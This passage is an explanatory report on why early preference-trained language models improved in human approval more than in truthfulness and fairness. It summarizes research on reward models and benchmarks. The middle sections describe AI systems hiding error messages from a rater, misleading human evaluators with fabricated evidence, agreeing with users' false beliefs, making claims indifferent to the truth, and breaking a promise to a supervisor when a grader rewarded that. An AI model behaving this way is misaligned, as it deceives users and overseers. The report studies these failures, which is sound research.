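# Why early preference-trained language models gained more in human approval than in truthfulness and fairness

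## What the first preference-trained models gained and did not gain

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to narrow language tasks such as summarizing. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published work that used it on general-purpose assistants, which take on whatever question or written task a user types in.

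People strongly preferred these assistants to the models the companies had started from. The truthfulness of the assistants' claims about the world also rose, but by an amount that depends heavily on who measures it and how. Toxic language became rarer only when the prompt asked for politeness. Social bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model describes or treats groups of people, did not fall on the tests OpenAI used and showed little sign of falling on Anthropic's.

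### How the training works

The clearest case is InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI built from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it was good at continuing documents but often failed to follow requests. When asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced a list of further story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps to follow such requests.

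The first step was supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up and some of which customers had sent to OpenAI's models. GPT-3 then learned to predict the text of these answers.

In the second step the contractors acted as raters. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. For a pair in which the rater preferred answer A to answer B, the training loss is

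−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the rater prefers A. Differences of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. The loss is small when the reward model puts a high probability on the choice the rater made. That choice is the only information from the rater in the formula. The reward model may learn something about falsehood if a rater ranks an answer lower because it is false, but the formula doesn't account for falsehoods the rater misses.

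The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of the raters who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, about 73%.

The third step was the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model received a customer's prompt, wrote an answer and got the reward model's number as its score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. What the model maximized was the reward minus a penalty:

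r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ).

π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, and π_old(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model from the first step would have given it. The penalty grows as the two probabilities drift apart. It is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension. They trained models of three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

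### What the tests ask

OpenAI measured approval by preference win rate, which is how often raters choose one model's answer over another's to the same prompt. It measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias mainly with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with fixed scoring rules. It did not try to measure honesty, which is whether what a model says matches what it internally represents as true, because nobody could determine what the model represented as true.

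*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 warned of arthritis. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" always passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. A person with internet access gave answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The largest GPT-3, with the standard prompt and human judges, did so 18.2% of the time. Its score is low partly because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly.

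*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tests for toxicity using about 100,000 sentence beginnings collected from web pages. The model continues each sentence, and an automated classifier, the Perspective API, estimates how likely the continuation is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

Both bias tests that OpenAI used consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences. Winogender, which Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), tests for bias about gender and occupation. In one pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" has completed the repair in the first sentence and that "she" has in the second. The paper warns that the test can show that a system is biased but can't prove that it isn't. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), by Nangia, Vania and colleagues, has 1,508 pairs covering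 nine types of bias in the United States. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group. In one pair, for example, a hard-working man is called Carl in one sentence and Jerome in the other.

Anthropic used a shortened form of a different test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Parrish and colleagues built *BBQ* (2021) from 58,492 questions about short scenes, some of which leave out the facts needed to answer. The model picks from three answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown", which is correct when the facts are missing (*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes the format concisely). In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while the grandson asks for one at the front, and the question is who was hearing impaired. The expected answer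 is the grandson, but a model relying on an age stereotype will name the grandparent.

### What InstructGPT gained

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, which had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences, so the preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the people who had trained it.

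Part of this advantage arose because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. When OpenAI added a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. InstructGPT's win rate was 73% against the 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

The first of two kinds of evidence on truthfulness comes from raters, who marked whether answers to closed-domain tasks, where everything in the answer should come from the input, contained invented material. GPT-3 invented content in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The prompts came from real customers, but this result covers only a small share of them. Summaries and closed question answering, the paper's two examples of closed-domain tasks, made up about 7% of the prompts. These are also the tasks where raters can check an answer against the source text.

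The other evidence comes from TruthfulQA, and the paper describes this result in two different ways. According to the introduction, InstructGPT produces true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which draws on human judges, calls the improvement "small but significant". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues changed "about twice as often" to "more often" but kept "small but significant".

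The scoring is the most likely source of the problem. Besides human judges, OpenAI used models trained to imitate human judges. By this automatic measure, the share of true and informative answers rose from 0.251 to 0.689 for the largest models. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached only 0.271, so nearly all of the rise came with the later stage of training. But Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, pointed out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains, according to the acknowledgements in both versions of the paper.

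Human judges found the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, yet its automatic score for true and informative answers was higher, at 0.285 compared with 0.193. Lin and colleagues' automatic judge matched human verdicts on truth 90 to 96% of the time for most models, but they had noticed that it had a strong tendency to rate longer answers as informative. A model that learned from its raters to write fuller answers would score higher as a result, although nobody has shown that this explains the increase.

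The gain in the automatic score also depended on the prompt. The 0.689 figure comes from a prompt with six sample questions and answers. When the prompt was instead an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the score rose from 0.226 to 0.494. With both the instruction and the samples, it rose only from 0.242 to 0.315, and InstructGPT tended to decline to answer, which is truthful but uninformative.

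Some improvement on TruthfulQA is nevertheless well supported. Lin and colleagues report outside researchers' results for newer models, including InstructGPT, based on answers scored by human judges. They describe significant progress over GPT-3 but a large remaining gap to human performance. The gain also appeared on the questions not filtered against GPT-3, though it was a couple of points smaller.

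When instructed to complete a sentence politely, respectfully and without bias, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the difference disappeared in both the automatic scores and the human ratings. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.400 against 0.285. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, so its toxicity rose or fell depending on the instruction. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic in the comparison, but raters liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or broken off.

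Scores on the bias tests barely changed. The score, which rises toward 1 as a model becomes more evenly divided between the two sentences in a pair, went from 0.735 for GPT-3 to 0.737 for InstructGPT on Winogender, and from 0.410 to 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs. With the respectful instruction added, InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on both tests.

### Putting the gains on one scale

An 85% win rate and a fall in invented content from 41% to 21% are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The usual first step is to convert both to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 85% win rate gives odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. A change in a rate between two models is measured by the odds ratio, the odds for one model divided by the odds for the other. The odds of invented content were 0.69 for GPT-3 and 0.27 for InstructGPT, a ratio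 of 2.6. Taking natural logarithms then puts both gains on a scale where zero means no change.

| Measure (InstructGPT against GPT-3) | Figure | Odds or odds ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 85% | 5.7 | 1.73 |
| Win rate when GPT-3 gets worked examples | 71% | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| Invented content, closed-domain tasks | 41% to 21% | 2.6 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA, automatic, sample questions | 0.251 to 0.689 | 6.6 | 1.89 |
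| TruthfulQA, automatic, instruction | 0.226 to 0.494 | 3.3 | 1.21 |
| TruthfulQA, automatic, both | 0.242 to 0.315 | 1.4 | 0.36 |

Reward models also work in log-odds, because σ converts a reward difference into a probability in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Anthropic's assistant, expresses preferences as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and gives the conversion as about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. On that scale, an 85% win rate is a lead of about 300 points.

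The largest number in the table's last column is for TruthfulQA, but it does not show that truthfulness kept pace with approval, because according to the acknowledgements it overstates the gain. Human judges rated 18.2% of GPT-3's answers true and informative. If that share had doubled, as the phrase "about twice as often" implies, the odds ratio would be 2.6 and its logarithm 0.94, almost the same as for invented content. A "small" improvement would give a lower figure.

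Even with perfect measurements, win rates would be hard to compare with error rates, because a win rate compares two models and an error rate describes one. Suppose a rater judges the models' closed-domain answers only on invented content, which GPT-3 produces 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. If their errors are independent, InstructGPT wins 32% of contests (0.41 × 0.79), GPT-3 wins 12% (0.21 × 0.59), and 55% are ties. Without the ties, InstructGPT wins 72%, or odds of 2.6, which equals the odds ratio between the two error rates. With the ties split evenly, it wins 60%. If InstructGPT errs only on prompts where GPT-3 also errs, it wins every decided contest. The same two error rates can therefore produce a win rate of 60%, 72% or 100%, depending on how one counts ties and whether the models fail on the same prompts.

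A win rate measures how often one answer looks better, not how much better it is, so a small improvement that every rater notices every time would give a win rate near 100%. A rater's choice also reflects everything about an answer, including whether it attempts the task at all. The drop from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 got some help shows how much attempting the task mattered. The samples also differ. The 85% is for the largest models on all kinds of customer prompts, the figures on invented content pool the three model sizes on a few kinds of task, and TruthfulQA consists of trick questions that no customer sent.

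As far as the tests go, it is safe to say that approval improved more than bias did, because the bias score did not change, which is a gain of zero on any scale. The claim is nearly as safe for toxicity. A 25% reduction is an odds ratio of at least 1.33 (a logarithm of 0.29, or more if toxic outputs were common), and there was no reduction without the instruction to be respectful. The case is weaker for truthfulness, where the record is better described as uneven than flat. Human raters found only a small gain on TruthfulQA, which supports the claim, as does the comparison of 85% with the imaginary judge's 72%. But invented content fell by half, which was a substantial gain, and when GPT-3 has worked examples to follow, the approval gain shrinks to about the same size on the log scale.

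### Anthropic's assistant and the three accounts

Anthropic's results, from a separately built model with different raters, were similar. Raters clearly preferred the trained assistant to the model it started from. In one comparison they chose its answers over those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues themselves advise treating that figure with caution. Preference training also improved the large models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size. Those scores may overstate the gain by an unknown amount, because Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) acknowledged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the multiple-choice versions had a flaw that could inflate scores.

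The assistant wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but Bai and colleagues distinguish this from removing the differences between groups. Its gender associations stayed very close to those of the underlying model. Scores on the short form of the BBQ bias benchmark also changed very little, but the models had shown hardly any bias on it before preference training, so the researchers suspected a problem with the measurement.

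Three accounts could explain this pattern, and different ones may be right about different properties. The rating account is that people comparing two answers often can't tell when one is false or unfair, so models could learn little about truthfulness or fairness from their ratings. The benchmark account is that the tests failed to measure the models' real behavior, so the scores are a poor guide to what changed when people used the models. The training-target account is that early training never targeted truthfulness or fairness, so any change in them was a side effect of training for something else.

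## First account: raters reward answers that only look true

According to the rating account, the reward model does not learn to penalize falsehoods that raters miss. The strong form of the account adds that false answers sometimes look better than true ones. Raters then choose the false answer, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more like it. Approval should therefore rise quickly, because the training optimizes for it directly, while truthfulness should rise only where raters can tell what is false.

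### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this idea into mathematical form. An AI system carries out a task, and the whole sequence of events has some true value to the rater, G. The rater sees only part of the sequence, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value to expect under that belief, G_obs. Between two sequences A and B, the rater prefers A with probability

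σ( k · ( G_obs(A) − G_obs(B) ) ),

where σ is the function from the reward model's loss and k is larger the more consistently the rater chooses. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore recovers G_obs in place of G, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. The trained system then maximizes how good its behavior looks.

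A sequence's overestimation error is how far G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is how far G_obs falls below G. A system shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than the truly best system and also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the truly best system but has a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's. They prove that if the best-looking system is not truly best, and the truly best system does not look best, the best-looking system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

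The main example is an AI system that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log file. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. After installing the drivers, the system can stop or try to install CUDA. If it tries, it can install CUDA in the normal way, so that a failure leaves an error message in the log, or add a command that hides error messages. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty, here 1 point, because the rater would object to it. A log that mentions only the drivers could therefore mean that the system stopped there or that it hid a failure.

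Suppose that the installation works half the time, and that a rater who sees only the drivers in the log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. The true value of installing is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 with errors logged and 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 with errors hidden. But the rater values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and RLHF selects it. The average overestimation error is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5.

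A rater would have to be very suspicious to prevent this. If the rater gives probability s to a hidden failure and the penalty for hiding is c, the rater values a silent log at 1 − s(5 + c). The system gains by hiding errors as long as this value exceeds −4, which means s is below 5 / (5 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 5/6, so the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that silence conceals a failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, the system switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

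Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, it is best to stop after the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will mistake stopping for a cover-up.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Looks worth, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Looks worth, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
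| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, called overjustification, the system attempts an installation that will probably fail, which lowers its true score by 3.5 points, because a visible failure looks better than silence.

The rater in these examples reasons correctly but lacks information. Telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes does not always help. When Lang and colleagues did so, the system found the best behavior in three of four test cases. In the fourth, with 50% success and 50% suspicion, it kept hiding errors because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to assign a separate value to a hidden failure.

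The failed installation example applies to answering questions with little change. If a model does not know an answer and admits it, the rater sees a failure. If it invents something plausible, the rater sees what may well be a success, and will prefer it unless strongly suspicious. This happened in Anthropic's 2022 work, where Bai and colleagues told raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer, yet the raters often preferred answers with broken links. In its worst errors, the reward model scored polished misinformation above an admission of ignorance.

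### What a preference score picks up

The model shows what could go wrong but not how much falsehood real raters miss. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lower the score people give a text. The 900 texts, mostly written by four language models, summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important, and a separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained.

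Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material also lowered it, but much less. The regression doesn't show whether raters overlooked these errors or noticed them and did not mind, because crowdworkers also marked the errors. Some evidence suggests that they overlooked many. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between annotators was 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. They also marked texts as less factual when Hosking and colleagues had deliberately paired them with the wrong prompt, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a claim is true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and judge the details by it.

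In a second experiment, the three researchers added a hidden instruction that made the models write either assertively or cautiously. They checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without the instruction, while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less.

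Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. They note that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and because the models differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show that preference training was the cause. The evidence about raters is stronger because the researchers varied the tone themselves. However, they measured truth by their own checks, which they concede were not strictly unbiased.

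### Careless raters and biased raters

Mistakes by raters do not in themselves prevent a model from learning to be truthful. Suppose that raters pick the true one of two otherwise equal answers only 58% of the time. The loss then teaches the reward model a gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32, in favor of the true answer. This is a weak signal, but reinforcement learning amplifies weak signals. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution of the training objective, reward minus a penalty for drifting away. In the notation used for InstructGPT, it gives each answer a probability proportional to

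π_old(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.32 in favor of the true answer would multiply its odds by exp(16), or about nine million. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it still shifts the odds toward the true answer. If raters' errors were random, the model would learn to give true answers more slowly, but it would still learn to give them.

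The rating account therefore works only if raters err in a consistent direction or care about something that competes with truth. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this could be assertiveness. Suppose that raters also prefer an assertive answer to a cautious one 70% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. If the effects of truth and assertiveness on reward add up, an assertive falsehood outscores a cautious truth by 0.53, and training favors the falsehood even though the same raters prefer truth when all else is equal.

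Shapira and colleagues analyze this effect for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated false belief. They divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. When training changes the model only a little, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average is lower. When training changes the model a lot, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement becomes more common. The shift is largest where the starting model often gives both kinds of answer, and it almost vanishes where the model already corrects the mistake nearly every time.

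The average reward gap in turn depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement to correction. Even if raters choose agreement most of the time, the reward may not favor it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, and reject it 99% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds add up to 9 × 0.41 − 4.60, which is about −0.9. The reward then favors correction, although raters usually preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. A few strong preferences from raters who know the facts can thus outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasing falsehood.

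Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions from collections that include TruthfulQA and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as a tentative guess at the answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart.

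These figures support a moderate version of the rating account. The reward models favored false answers on a large minority of questions and true answers on the rest, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The net effect on truthfulness would then depend on the mix of questions and the strength of the training, which fits the uneven results of 2022 better than a general failure would. However, the reward models tested were not those of InstructGPT or Anthropic's assistant, and the standard TruthfulQA has no user suggestions.

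Raters may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs are the main cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic collected its data this way, with crowdworkers talking to the model and choosing between two answers at each step.

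### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit these weaknesses. They compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, on two tasks where the right answer is known. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Each task used a small model with about 7 billion parameters.

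For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other was a general model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers by two models. For the programs, they rewarded each program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, without using a reward model, because people in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by trying a few simple inputs.

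The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes for each verdict, while students could run the program and had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

| Setting | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
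|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column compares the two versions of the model only on problems that both got wrong. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the raters did not become careless. In each setting, at least 71% of the raters made more errors when judging the trained model's answers.

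When arguing for wrong answers, both the untrained and trained models made up evidence. The untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other answer, while the trained model's was coherent and included convincing statistics. One program by the trained model passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it but only 26.8% of the tests in the full set.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than in the original training. On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. On programs, raters' confidence matched their accuracy better than before.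 The same algorithm affected raters differently depending on what it rewarded, as the rating account predicts.

The main result is disputed, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to game, may explain much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

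In the original paper, Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument, which leaves out the passage. This is a weakness because a reward model without the passage can judge an argument only by how plausible it sounds, so training against it will favor plausible arguments regardless of what human raters would have noticed. The programming experiment has a related problem, since the researchers chose the two-test reward themselves without using human preferences. In defense of that reward, they report that it correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

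The rises in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but the figures for the models before reinforcement learning do not depend on the disputed part. Readers who had the text and a bonus for being right still gave the wrong verdict in more than 40% of cases, as did students who could run the code in 31%. Three minutes is very little time for 5,000 tokens, but commercial raters also work under time limits. A reward model trained on judgments like these would learn only a little about truth.

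### Models that stop tracking the truth

More recent work has asked whether preference training can change what a model reports without changing what it knows. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant in 3,600 scenarios in which the user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or is inconclusive. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

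Before this training, the assistant said that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the opposite. Afterwards, these figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. When the product did have the feature, the assistant said so 97.8% of the time. A positive claim had become the normal answer, and the association between the assistant's information and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

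Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model represented as true by asking it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and measuring the probability it gave each option. These probabilities changed much less than its claims did. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. If the multiple-choice probability is a fair measure of what the model represents, then the model became less honest, as this report uses the term, as well as less truthful.

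The experiment comes close to Lang and colleagues' model in practice. The user can't see the feature, a false claim pleases the user as much as a true one, and training produces deceptive inflation. It is also an extreme case, showing how far preference training can push a model toward deception when the rater can't see the relevant facts. OpenAI's contractors did not stand to gain from good news about a product, and many of their prompts asked for a story or a summary, where there was no hidden fact to misreport.

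Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked at a further possibility, that a model comes to act on its beliefs about whatever grades it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

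The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. With more training, the model's honesty depended more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

Under the rating account, a model of this kind would be the worst case, since it could search for the rater's blind spots instead of finding them by chance. But o3's graders in this run scored task performance rather than expressing human preferences, and the result does not show whether the much weaker models of 2022 represented their raters at all. The account does not depend on their doing so. In Lang and colleagues' example, training favors hiding errors simply because it earns a higher reward.

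### Why truthfulness improved at all

OpenAI's results are the main problem for this account. InstructGPT made up less material than GPT-3, and its automatic TruthfulQA score rose mainly during the training stage that used ratings. Bai and colleagues' larger models also improved on that test. These gains would be hard to explain if ratings contained no information about truth.

A defender of the account can reply that truthfulness improved most where raters could check it. Closed-domain tasks are the best example. A rater who reads a summary next to the original article can spot an invented detail and mark the summary down, which trains the reward model to do the same. By contrast, users of the shopping assistant had no way to check its claims, and its false claims about unknown features became four times as common. The two results come from different models and different kinds of feedback,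 but both are consistent with the reply.

The reply is weaker than it looks. Invented content fell between GPT-3 and the finished InstructGPT, which was trained on both example answers and ratings. Some or even all of the improvement could therefore have come from supervised fine-tuning on the example answers, but the reply depends on it having come from raters who compared answers with sources.

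Raters can also miss errors when they have the source at hand. Hosking and colleagues found that misstatements of the source material lowered a text's ratings only slightly, as did factual errors, and that crowdworkers missed many of both. Wen and colleagues' readers had the full passage and still accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers the model gave before any reinforcement learning. Whether raters catch an error probably depends on how much effort checking takes. Comparing a short summary with a short article is quicker than looking for one fact in a long story. If so, this account predicts that truthfulness improves in proportion to how easy it is to catch a falsehood.

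TruthfulQA is a harder test because it provides no source text, and a rater who shares one of its misconceptions will prefer the false answer, believing it to be true. If raters could reward truth only by checking answers against a source, training should have left the score unchanged or lowered it. The small gain that OpenAI's human judges found is close to no change, but outside researchers who relied on human scoring also found an improvement. Anthropic found a gain on the multiple-choice version, where a model picks from fixed answers and so can't improve its score by writing longer or sounding more confident, although a flaw in that version leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

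Refusals are unlikely to explain this improvement. Refusing to answer would raise a model's score for truth alone, but raters in Hosking and colleagues' data penalized refusals more than any other error, so training on human ratings should have made models refuse less often.

A better explanation is that many raters already know the correct answers. Lin and colleagues looked for questions that some people would get wrong, but many others get them right. Someone who has read that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis can reject the claim that it does without a source text. Where most raters know the truth, their choices favor it on average, and reinforcement learning amplifies even a small average preference. This explanation fits the results of Shapira and colleagues, in which the reward models scored corrections at least as high as agreement with the user's mistake on 60 to 70%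 of questions.

The rating account can explain the improvement on TruthfulQA if it drops the claim that raters can't see falsehood, and says instead that a model becomes more truthful on the points where its raters can tell true from false, whether from a source or from their own knowledge. A rival explanation is that the model learns a general habit of accuracy from the prompts where raters catch errors, and then applies it everywhere. Anthropic's gain grew with model size, which fits this rival explanation, since larger models have more knowledge to draw on.

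The two explanations predict different scores on questions about which the raters themselves held misconceptions. If models become more truthful only where raters know the truth, scores on those questions should have stayed flat or fallen while the rest improved. If penalizing the errors that raters catch makes models more accurate in general, scores should have risen on those questions too.

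## First account applied to bias: unfairness rarely shows in a single answer

A rater with enough time and the right sources could in principle catch any false claim in a single answer, but much social bias shows only across many answers. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times for a short story about a mechanic, and the mechanic is a man in 95 of them. Each story may be well written, and there is nothing wrong with a story about a male mechanic, so even careful raters have no reason to give any one of the 95 a lower rating. Because nobody rates the stories as a set, the ratings don't reflect the skew.

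The training objective doesn't penalize the skew either, because it rewards each answer separately. If stories about men and women get the same reward, the average reward is the same whether the model writes about 95 men, 50 or none. Paying raters more or giving them more time would not change this, so the rating account is stronger for this kind of bias than for falsehood.

OpenAI's raters did see several answers at once, ranking four to nine for each prompt. In the mechanic example, a set of nine stories would contain only men 63% of the time, and an attentive rater might notice. But a ranking records only which answers are better than others, so a rater who found the whole set one-sided had no way to report it.

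### A chatbot with a rule against stereotypes

Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a more demanding test of the account because DeepMind explicitly instructed its raters to look for stereotypes. The chatbot answers factual questions with the help of web search. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

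Raters did two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies, much as OpenAI's raters did. In the other, they were given a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then marked whether it had. One of the 23 rules forbade stereotypes and other harmful generalizations about groups. Others forbade offering financial advice and claiming to be human. Asking about specific rules made the verdicts more consistent. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

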